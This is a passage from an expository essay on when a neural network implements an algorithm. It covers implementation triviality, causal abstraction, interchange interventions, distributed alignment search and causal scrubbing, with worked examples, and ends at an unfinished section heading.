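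Under this condition, one mapping, fixed in advance, has to cover both runs. If we could choose new labels for each run, we could make almost any pair match, just as we made the rock add upwards and downwards in the same four minutes.

Even a single mapping can produce a trivial match. It might check the flag in the squaring program, then read the running total from memory if the flag is 1 and calculate a suitable total if the flag is 0. Both runs would then appear to add odd numbers, although only one of them does. If the mapping's work is limited, this extra calculation counts toward the limit. Researchers who match networks to algorithms use an alignment map, a function that re-describes a network's activations, and they face the same problem when they decide how complicated it may be.

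### Gates and calculators

*Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* distinguishes two ways that claims about computation can become trivial. The first concerns the relation between a physical system and a computation, which is the problem with the rock. The second concerns what makes a computation the one it is and not another. The conditions above address the first problem much better than the second.

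An electrical gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND-gate if high voltage counts as 1. The same gate is an OR-gate if low voltage counts as 1, since its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Nothing in the gate itself favours either labelling. Under both, the gate has separate parts, the states we group together are alike, and the mapping is short.

The philosopher William MacAskill used a similar example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as though it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. For instance, if someone predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of its procedure, the agent should take into account that the prediction will match its choice. Applying the theory therefore requires a way to tell when two systems run the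 same algorithm.

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, they run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill concludes that there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is right, and so no fact about when the theory applies.

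One reply is that the theory requires only a dependable link between the two outputs. When our calculator shows 12, the foreign one shows −12, whatever the minus sign means there. An agent that knows one display can work out the other, just as it could use a predictor that always wrote down the opposite of its choice. MacAskill anticipated this reply and thought the same indeterminacy would affect any account of how different algorithms are related. His calculators don't establish that, because their displays stay linked under both readings. Another reply is that the calculators, as he describes them, might share every internal step before the display, which we can check without deciding what the minus sign means.

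The example is even less troubling when we compare two runs of one calculator, because whatever we decide about the minus sign applies to both. Likewise, if we exchange 0 and 1 in the ordinary gate, we rename what it does in every run at once, so any two runs that matched before will still match.

Shagrir's gate is different, because moving its cut-off changes which voltages we group together. Consider two runs of it:

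| Inputs | Output | Cut-off at 5 volts (AND) | Cut-off at 2.5 volts (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 volts | 7 volts | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 3 volts | 4 volts | 1 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

The two runs are exactly alike if the cut-off is 2.5 volts, but they have different inputs and different outputs if it is 5 volts. So when we compare runs, we can often ignore the labels' names, but not how the labels group the physical states. Once we state the grouping, whether the runs match is an objective matter, as Chalmers says of implementation in general.

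### Parts that do nothing during a run

Almost every condition so far depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. This is a problem for single runs, because that behavior may depend on parts that did nothing during the run.

*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) illustrates the difficulty with a computer built from water troughs. A full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for another, and pipes and valves carry out a program. Suppose we record every change the computer makes during one run. We then line up new troughs in the right order and pull a simple device along the line to fill or empty each trough as it passes. This second machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, reproduces the activity of the original run. But it would do the same thing whatever the input, so it doesn't implement the program.

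Maudlin then connects copies of the original computer to Olympia's troughs. If a trough isn't in the expected state, a copy takes over and continues the program correctly. On the original run, every trough is in the expected state, so the copies never move. But the machine now also responds correctly to every other input, and seems to implement the program. If we block the connections to the copies, it no longer does either, although nothing that happens during the run has changed.

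He was arguing against the idea that a system is conscious because it runs the right program. If consciousness depends on what is physically happening at the time, blocking a connection that carries nothing shouldn't affect it. But as most philosophers define running a program, whether a system runs one does depend on such connections. He therefore argued that consciousness can't consist in running a program. We can accept the puzzle about idle parts without taking a side on consciousness. Parts that did nothing seem equally irrelevant to how a particular run reached its answer.

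Colin Klein answered in 2008 by defining implementation through dispositions instead of counterfactuals. A disposition is a tendency an object has because of what it is like, such as the fragility of a glass. An object can have a disposition even when the matching counterfactual is false. For example, a glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. In Klein's account, each step of a computation must be the exercise of a suitable disposition. The system doesn't need parts that would matter only for other inputs, so it can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

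On Klein's view, the original water computer still carries out the program on this run if we block an idle pipe. Olympia doesn't seem to carry it out, with or without the copies, because the moving device makes all the changes and the contents of the earlier troughs play no part. Klein's view also explains why we can delete the squaring program's multiplying branch without affecting an adding run. The adding run still exercises the same dispositions.

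It is harder to say which parts of a neural network are idle. Deleting a unit and checking whether the run changes is an unreliable test, because deleting a unit usually means setting its value to zero. A unit that is already at zero will then pass as idle whether or not that zero matters. Suppose a network opens a door unless one of its units detects smoke. On a run without smoke, that unit is at zero, so deleting it makes no difference, even though the absence of smoke is part of why the door opened. We find this out only by raising the unit's value and seeing that the door stays shut.

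Raising or lowering values can also mislead us, because it may activate idle parts. If we change the contents of one of Olympia's troughs while the copies are connected, a copy takes over and does what the original computer would have done. We might conclude that the undisturbed run had been following the program. To avoid this mistake, we have to keep the copies from running while we change the trough. Olympia's moving device then continues as before, while the original computer, given the same change to a trough it was about to read, does something different.

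## How does causal abstraction define carrying out an algorithm?

Causal abstraction defines carrying out an algorithm in terms of interventions. To intervene is to change part of a system and observe the effects, as we had to do to find out whether the contents of one of Olympia's troughs mattered. We describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. Roughly, the network carries out the algorithm if the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

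### Causal models

A causal model has a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can run the model by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forwards until every variable has a value.

For example, the method that squares 4 by adding odd numbers has four running totals as its variables. The rules are T₁ = 1, T₂ = T₁ + 3, T₃ = T₂ + 5 and T₄ = T₃ + 7, so a run gives 1, 4, 9 and 16. A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If we replace the rule for T₂ with T₂ = 10, the later totals become 15 and 22, as they did when we changed the memory cell in the squaring program.

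In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard use a circuit for a slightly harder task. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike, and so are a circle with a square and a star with a triangle. A pair of circles and a star with a triangle are not alike. Psychologists use the task to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but experimenters haven't found the ability in other primates or in pigeons.

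The circuit, M, has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, then B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. If we keep the same inputs but force B₁ to be 1, C becomes 1.

Giving the circuit an input is also an intervention, since it fixes the values of A₁ to A₄. Any condition on interventions therefore covers ordinary runs too.

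### Two routes to one result

Suppose we have a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as the circuit M. We need two translations. One, written τ (tau), turns a full list of L's values into a list of H's values. The other, written ω (omega), turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i on an agreed list,

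τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here Run(L, i) means the values that all of L's variables take when we run L under the intervention i. On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right-hand side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values for all of the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones. Also, if one intervention on L includes everything that another does, the same must hold for their translations under ω.

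*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) introduced this definition. Its models allow for chance, so its equation compares the probabilities of different results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) adapted the definition to networks whose output depends only on the input, and extended it to a broader kind of intervention.

The equation is easy to satisfy if the list of interventions is short. If the only item on the list is "do nothing", Putnam's rock satisfies the equation, because our labels translate its one history into the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes the same general point and adds a problem that comes from using probabilities. We can sometimes delete a causal link from the simpler model and keep the transformation exact by exchanging equally probable values.

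In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2019) responded with a series of stricter definitions. They made τ determine ω, so we can't choose separately which interventions count as matching. In their "strong" version, every possible intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the system. They also argued that τ must be surjective, meaning every combination of the algorithm's values must stand for some state of the system. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls surjectivity essential to any abstraction. The rock fails this condition because its single history gives only one list of totals, while the adding method also allows others, such as 1, 10, 15 and 22.

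### Grouping a network's units

Constructive abstraction is the strictest definition in the series. We divide the detailed model's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and may leave some variables out. For each group, we write a map from the group's values to the values of the corresponding algorithm variable. These maps determine τ and ω. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the detailed model if the equation holds for every hard intervention that the maps can translate.

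Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the circuit M is a constructive abstraction of a small network. The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two layers of four units each, and one output, y. Its units use the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, which is called ReLU. The first layer is:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and h₃ + h₄ is the distance between x₃ and x₄. The next layer compares the two distances and also passes them on:

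- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
- k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)
- k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

To match the network to the circuit, we pair each input with the corresponding A. We set B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ to 1 if h₃ and h₄ are equal, and C to 1 if y is zero or less. We ignore the second layer. Here are four inputs worked out by hand:

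| Inputs | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values of B₁, B₂ and C match the circuit's for the same inputs. The last row shows why two of the output's weights are negative. The total there is −1.98, which ReLU replaces with zero. If those weights were +0.99, y would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify two mismatched pairs as unlike.

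Now we intervene in the run on 1, 0, 1, 1 by forcing h₁ and h₂ to 0, the values they have when the first two inputs match. The whole second layer becomes 0, so y is 0 and C is 1. We then make the corresponding change in the circuit by forcing B₁ to 1. B₂ is also 1, so C is 1, the same result the network gave.

The value of y depends only on the two distances. With inputs of 0 and 1, each distance is 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Each distance is still 0 or 1 if we replace the values of h₁ and h₂, or of h₃ and h₄, with values from another run. The table's four rows therefore cover all sixteen inputs and all of these interventions. Geiger and colleagues built a larger version for three shapes, which has 81 possible inputs, and checked it with code. In that version, there are 81³, or 531,441, interventions that take both comparisons from other runs.

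The match can fail if we force the units to values that never occur in a run. If we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, they are equal, so by our rule B₁ should be 1. But their sum is 2, so if the other pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and C is 0, while the circuit gives 1. The definition avoids this by letting us leave the map undefined for values that no input produces. This is reasonable because we want to know how the network behaves when it is working normally, but it means the match doesn't show how the network behaves in abnormal states.

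Whether the network matches the circuit also depends on the range of inputs. Suppose we give the network 200, 0, 1, 0. The numbers in each pair differ, so the right answer is 1. But the distances are 200 and 1, and y is 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network answers 0. This error doesn't count against the match, because the circuit's inputs can only be 0 or 1. Anyone who says the network carries out the circuit's algorithm should also say for which inputs.

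### When merging values goes wrong

Geiger and colleagues prove that we can always break such a mapping into three steps. For our network, we drop the second layer, merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and then treat the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same, since both mean that the first pair doesn't match. Merging values is safe only if the differences between them don't matter later.

One of Geiger and colleagues' own examples seems to break this rule. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. It has three units, ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b), and its output is half their sum. For 1 and 3, the output is half of 0 + 2 + 4, which is 3. The proposed algorithm checks whether a is at least as large as b, then returns a if so and b otherwise. A yes-or-no variable replaces the first two units. Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the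 network, and on ordinary runs it always predicts the network's output.

But suppose we run the network on 1 and 3 and give the first two units the values they have for 3 and 1, which are 2 and 0. The output is half of 2 + 0 + 4, which is still 3. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets the result of its comparison to "a is larger", so the algorithm returns 1. The outputs differ because the network adds half the gap between the numbers to their average, whichever is larger, instead of choosing one of them.

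### Changing the variables

The small network was easy to match because its designers gave each comparison its own units. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that when researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they couldn't match the comparisons to separate groups of units. They found a match only after describing one layer in different coordinates.

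Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Between the inputs and the output are two variables:

- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The variables y₁ and y₂ are the coordinates of the point (x₁, x₂) on axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each depends on both inputs, so copying y₁ from another run changes the recorded values of both. If we tilt the axes back, we recover x₁ and x₂ as separate variables. To change the recovered x₁ from 0 to 1 without changing x₂, we add 0.94 to y₁ and subtract 0.34 from y₂.

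This operation replaces the rules for y₁ and y₂ with new rules. It isn't a hard intervention on them, which would replace their rules with constants, because their resulting values depend on x₂. Geiger and colleagues call any such operation an interventional. An example is "change the tens digit to 9", which turns 347 into 397 and 512 into 592. It works like a hard intervention on a variable for the tens digit. Changing two different digits gives the same result in either order, and changing the same digit twice gives the same result as making only the later change. Geiger and colleagues require these two properties of the interventionals they use. "Replace x with 1 − x" doesn't qualify, because doing it twice restores the original value.

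A translation is a reversible change of variables, so each full list of old values corresponds to exactly one list of new values. When applied to a network's activations, a translation is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation always gives an exact transformation, but it can't separate everything we might want to. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) consider three concepts that a network stores as three directions in a two-dimensional plane. The directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and we can't set all three concepts independently. They propose a looser framework for such cases.

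An algorithm H is an abstraction-under-translation of a system L if we can translate L into new variables so that H is a constructive abstraction of the result. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm only if this condition holds. They call the principle "No Computation without Abstraction", after Fodor's slogan about representation.

The principle states a necessary condition, so someone who thinks that computation also requires representation can accept it and add that requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to treat the condition as sufficient for a minimal notion of implementation, even though it does not limit how complicated the translation may be.

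### The same algorithm or a different one?

Their second circuit, M*, shows how much a translation can change. It has the same inputs and output as M, but replaces B₁ and B₂ with D₁ and D₂. Like B₁, D₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal. D₂ is the answer to the whole task, calculated from all four inputs, and C copies it.

To translate M* into M, we use D₁ as B₁, and set B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 if they aren't:

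| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This works because if you know the answer to the whole task and whether the left pair matches, you can deduce whether the right pair matches. Each row has a different combination of D₁ and D₂ and a different combination of B₁ and B₂, so we can also translate back. By the definition above, M and M* each meet the condition for implementing the other.

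But the two circuits respond differently to simple interventions. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, both output 0. If we force B₁ to 1 in M, the output changes to 1. If we force D₁ to 1 in M*, nothing else changes, because C depends only on D₂. To imitate the intervention on M, we have to force D₁ to 1 and replace the rule for D₂ with "1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, otherwise 0". D₂ and the output are then both 1.

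One could argue that M and M* are the same algorithm described in two ways, since the two descriptions contain the same information and every intervention on one has a matching operation on the other. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model", and gave no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

But it seems more useful to call them different algorithms. The left comparison affects the answer in M but not in M*, just as the running total has no effect in a multiplying run. M would make mistakes if B₁ broke, but M* would still answer every question correctly if D₁ broke. The operation that makes M* behave like M also gives D₂ a new rule that compares the right-hand pair. M* has no separate variable for that comparison, so we are adding it ourselves, much as the person who labels a waterfall's states adds the chess moves.

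Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that many people would deny that M* carries out M's algorithm, but they think this reflects a view about what makes a good explanation. Either way, we can't settle what a device is doing from the diagram of M* alone, because the diagram doesn't show how D₂ gets its value. A device might compute D₂ by comparing each pair separately and then comparing the results, in which case a more detailed model of that device would contain the steps of M.

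### Approximate matches

An exact match fails if a single intervention gives the wrong result, so it is too strict a requirement for most trained networks. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the two sides of the equation agree. We have to choose how to compare the two results of an intervention, how often to use each intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number. We can then call the match good enough if that number passes some threshold.

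In one of their examples, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the simpler one adds only the last digits. For 23 + 15, the last digit of the true sum is 8, and the simpler model also gives 3 + 5 = 8. For 27 + 15, the last digit of the true sum is 2, but the simpler model gives 7 + 5 = 12. The simpler model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so its average error is 4.5.

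The same model is exactly right 55% of the time, and its worst error is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the worst error instead of the average. This is safer if a rare failure would be serious, but one odd case can give an otherwise excellent match a bad score. A single case affects the average less, but the average depends on which interventions we test most.

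Approximation also raises the question of what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network handles every input as M would, except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. We could say that it carries out M approximately and gets this pair wrong, or that it exactly carries out a version of M with an exception for this pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that, strictly speaking, their definition favours the second description. They add that the first may still explain more, perhaps because M is simpler, or because the rest of the system tends to correct the odd answer. The squaring program raised the same problem when its adding branch stopped after 1,000 additions.

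### From a whole system to two runs

All these definitions compare a system with an algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a family of definitions of equivalence between two causal models, in its case a network and an algorithm that the network might implement. Experiments often use two inputs, a "base" input that the network processes and a "source" input that is run only to supply a value to insert into the base run. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) requires the algorithm to match the network for every pair of inputs in a dataset, so success is a fact about the network across that dataset.

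Even a perfect match may not show whether two runs use the same mechanism, since the squaring program carries out its branching algorithm perfectly whether it multiplies or adds. An approximate score can hide the same difference. Suppose we test whether the program adds odd numbers by changing the running total in many runs. The adding method predicts the result whenever the flag is 1 and never when it is 0, so the score is the percentage of test runs with the flag at 1. The same program could score 90% or 10% depending on which runs we test, and we couldn't tell from either score that all the failures come from runs with the flag at 0.

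We also have to choose the level at which to compare the runs. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the small network detects the mismatch in the first pair with h₁, and with 0, 1, 1, 1 it uses h₂. In both runs, the circuit M has B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. So the runs are the same at the level of the circuit but rely on different units. The proof that M is an abstraction of the network doesn't determine which level we should use to judge whether the reasoning was the same.

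An algorithm is easier to match if we apply the equation to only one input at a time. On 1, 0, 1, 1, the right-hand pair matches, so B₂ is 1 and C always equals B₁, whatever value we force B₁ to take. If we intervene only on B₁, the rule "copy the left comparison" fits this run as well as M does. To distinguish the two, we also have to force B₂ to 0. M then outputs 1, because both comparisons are 0, while the copying rule still outputs 0.

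## How are such claims tested on a real network?

To force B₂ to 0 in a trained network, we would need to know which activations represent 0, and they aren't labeled. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying in the activations from another run in which, according to the algorithm, B₂ is 0.

### Swapping one value

We choose a variable in the algorithm and the part of the network that we think carries it. We run the network on a source input and record that part's activations. Then we run the network on a base input, but overwrite the same part with the recorded activations. We make the matching swap in the algorithm by running it on the base input with the variable fixed at the value it takes on the source input. The swap succeeds if the network and the algorithm give the same output.

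*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the carried digit in addition as an example. The base sum is 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 is 12, the schoolbook method carries a 1 and gets 42. The source sum is 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 leaves nothing to carry. Adding 17 and 25 with the source's carry gives 32. If the network also outputs 32 after we copy activations from the source run into the base run, we have good evidence that those activations hold the carry, because 32 is the right answer to neither sum. If it outputs 42, the copied activations made no difference, and if it outputs 77, they probably contained the whole answer.

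Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network almost identical to the earlier model with tilted axes. It also decides whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but its two units tilt the axes the other way:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
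- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we think that h₁ carries x₁ and h₂ carries x₂. We can take 0, 1 as the base input and copy h₁ from each possible source:

| Source | h₁ from source | h₂ from base | Sum | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | no | no |
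| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.88 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | no | yes |

Three of these four swaps succeed, so the IIA is 75%. All twelve swaps into the other three base inputs succeed too, which brings the IIA to 15 out of 16, or 94%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because copying a value that the network never uses would already score 75%. The network would still give its original answer for the base input, which matches the algorithm's prediction for 12 of the 16 pairs.

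The one failure occurs because h₁ mixes the two inputs. If we undo the tilt, the base has coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). We copy the source's first coordinate into the base, which gives (1, 1), and tilt the axes again. This makes h₁ 0.60 and h₂ 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs yes. With this change of coordinates, all 16 swaps succeed.

### Learning the rotation

We knew the right angle because we could see the weights. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), in which a computer learns the rotation. Like a rotation of two activations, a rotation of 16 preserves distances and angles, and we can undo it exactly.

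The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. For each training example, the computer rotates the base and source activations, copies the variable's coordinates from the source into the base, rotates the result back and finishes the base run. Coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) says these coordinates can hold activity that has no effect on behaviour.

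The computer then calculates a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network now gives to the answer the algorithm predicts. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The computer adjusts the rotation to reduce the total loss, leaving the network's weights and the algorithm unchanged. Because this procedure looks for a rotation that makes swaps succeed, we should judge the result on pairs of inputs not used in the search.

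Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on the same-different task, the earlier one about whether two pairs of objects are alike. They trained a network with three layers, and it got every answer right, even for objects it hadn't seen before. They then tested three algorithms that also solve the task. One has a variable for each pair's comparison, one has a variable only for the left pair's comparison, and one just stores the identity of the first object until the last step. With 16 units in each layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the IIA was:

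| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left comparison only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is about 50%. When the researchers searched for groups of units without rotating anything, the best IIA for both comparisons was only 60%. So the first layer seems to carry the two comparisons, but each is spread over many units. The low scores in later layers may mean that the network has combined the comparisons by then, which would leave nothing separate to swap.

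The researchers calculated these scores on the same pairs they used to fit the rotation, although they also set aside 19,200 pairs for testing. This overlap probably matters little here, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles and they fitted it to 640,000 pairs. It matters more in their other experiment, on the language model BERT, where the rotation had almost 295,000 angles and they fitted it to at most 24,000 examples.

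BERT's task was to decide whether one sentence makes another true when they differ by a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, then he is talking to someone in a car. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the researchers could split that variable's coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. BERT was apparently still storing the two words separately at that point and hadn't yet computed whether one implied the other. Even a perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that a network has already computed the variable. The same check on the left comparison in the same-different network did no better than chance, which suggests that this network had made the comparison.

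The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It found nothing in small ones, but the IIA rose once the layer was far larger than the input. They took this as confirmation that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. It is also a reason for caution, because with a big enough layer, DAS can evidently raise the IIA even when the network has learned nothing.

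### Larger models

In the original version of DAS, researchers had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Mueller and colleagues then built a shared test for methods of this kind, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Researchers fit their methods on public examples and submit them for scoring on private ones, so nobody can tune a method to the final test. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report scores for several language models. For Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, the best IIA in any layer was:

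| Variable | Copying all activations at one place | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the right option in the list | 68% | 91% |
| Country a city is in | 53% | 64% |
| Carried digit in addition | 45% | 65% |

For the first variable, finding the right layer was enough, and the rotation didn't raise the best score. The IIA of 65% for the carried digit could mean that Llama adds numbers without using a carry, or that it stores the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. For Gemma-2, a smaller model, DAS reached only 35%, the same as copying everything.

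Entrants in a 2025 competition raised the country score to 79% by adding non-linear steps to DAS, but Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't have. An intermediate score also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues therefore sort inputs by whether swaps between them succeed.

### Causal scrubbing

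Interchange interventions usually change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, instead proposed making only replacements that shouldn't affect the answer if the hypothesis is right, and as many of them as possible. If the network still performs well, the hypothesis passes.

In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D but is irrelevant. Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7, so the right answer is yes. We work backwards from the output:

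1. We pick a random input with the same answer, such as 1, 9, 2. Its first number fails the check and its second passes.
2. For A, we pick a random input whose first number also fails, such as 2, 8, 5. For B, we pick one whose second number also passes, such as 7, 4, 0. For C, any input will do.
3. We run A on the 2, but take the other two numbers from another random input, since A should ignore them. We treat B in the same way, keeping only the 4.
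4. We feed the resulting activations of A, B and C into D, and compare its answer with the right answer for 5, 6, 7.

We repeat this for many inputs and average the network's loss. Redwood scores a hypothesis 100% if the average loss equals the untouched network's, and 0% if it equals the loss when the right answers are shuffled at random.

Redwood replaces irrelevant activations with ones from other runs because setting them to zero can give misleading results, as it did with the smoke-detecting unit. If we take that unit's value from random runs instead, some of those runs will contain smoke and the door will stay shut.

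The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They thought two of its attention heads, components that gather information from other positions in the text, compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third detected any place where a parenthesis closed before it had opened. This hypothesis scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads worked, 84% with details of the third, and 72% with both. A vague hypothesis can outscore a more informative one because adding detail allows more replacements, which gives the hypothesis more ways to fail.

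The researchers also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text. If "A B" has appeared before and the text now ends in "A", the model tends to predict "B". A simple account of how it does this scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after they added comparisons of three consecutive word-pieces and several extra routes for information to the account.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that these results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability research. He thought few others had adopted causal scrubbing partly because "it makes your explanations look bad", and he believed the explanations were in fact bad. Another researcher replied that people had used the method on toy networks, and that an explanation of how one network did modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

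### When the tests disagree

Both tests use the final output to evaluate a hypothesis, and they can check only the steps that the hypothesis mentions. If the hypothesis is just "the program squares n", runs that add and runs that multiply will both pass.

But a more detailed hypothesis can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a network has two units, u₁ and u₂, which copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, and it answers yes if both are 1. Someone proposes that each unit stores both inputs, and that the network reads x₂ from u₁ and x₁ from u₂. The proposal is false, although it predicts the right answer on every ordinary run.

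Causal scrubbing gives the hypothesis a score of 100%. If u₁ stores both inputs, we may replace its activation only with one from a run with the same two inputs, so the replacement changes nothing. Interchange interventions show the mistake. If the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 1, copying u₁ makes both units 1 and the network answers yes. According to the hypothesis, it should combine the source's x₂ = 1 with the base's x₁ = 0 and answer no. Over all 16 pairs, the IIA is only 63%.

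A hypothesis that treats every detail as relevant generally can't fail causal scrubbing, because it permits no replacements that change the activations. A report of a high score should therefore include the number of activations the test changed.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction, because they treat the parts of the network that a claim doesn't mention differently. Suppose we correctly claim that u₁ carries x₁, but leave open how x₂ reaches the output. In an interchange intervention on u₁, u₂ keeps its base value and every swap succeeds. Causal scrubbing treats u₂ as irrelevant and replaces its value with one from a random run. This lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 75% if the four possible inputs are equally common.

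The interchange result is fair if we claimed only that u₁ carries x₁. But causal scrubbing is more useful for deciding whether two runs share their reasoning, because the runs might differ in a part that our claim left out.

Averaging can hide errors too. Suppose a network adds four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and wrongly adds 2 to the total. Someone proposes that the network ignores the last number. When we replace that number at random, it stays the same half the time, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time it changes from 1 to −1 and the error becomes 0, and a quarter of the time it changes from −1 to 1 and the error becomes 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes even though half the outputs have changed.

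IIA compares the network with the algorithm separately for each swap, so errors can't cancel in this way. An algorithm that added the first three numbers and then 2 would be wrong by 1 every time and score 0%. Causal scrubbing can also catch the mistake if we compare the outputs before and after the replacements for each input, not just the averages.

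## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

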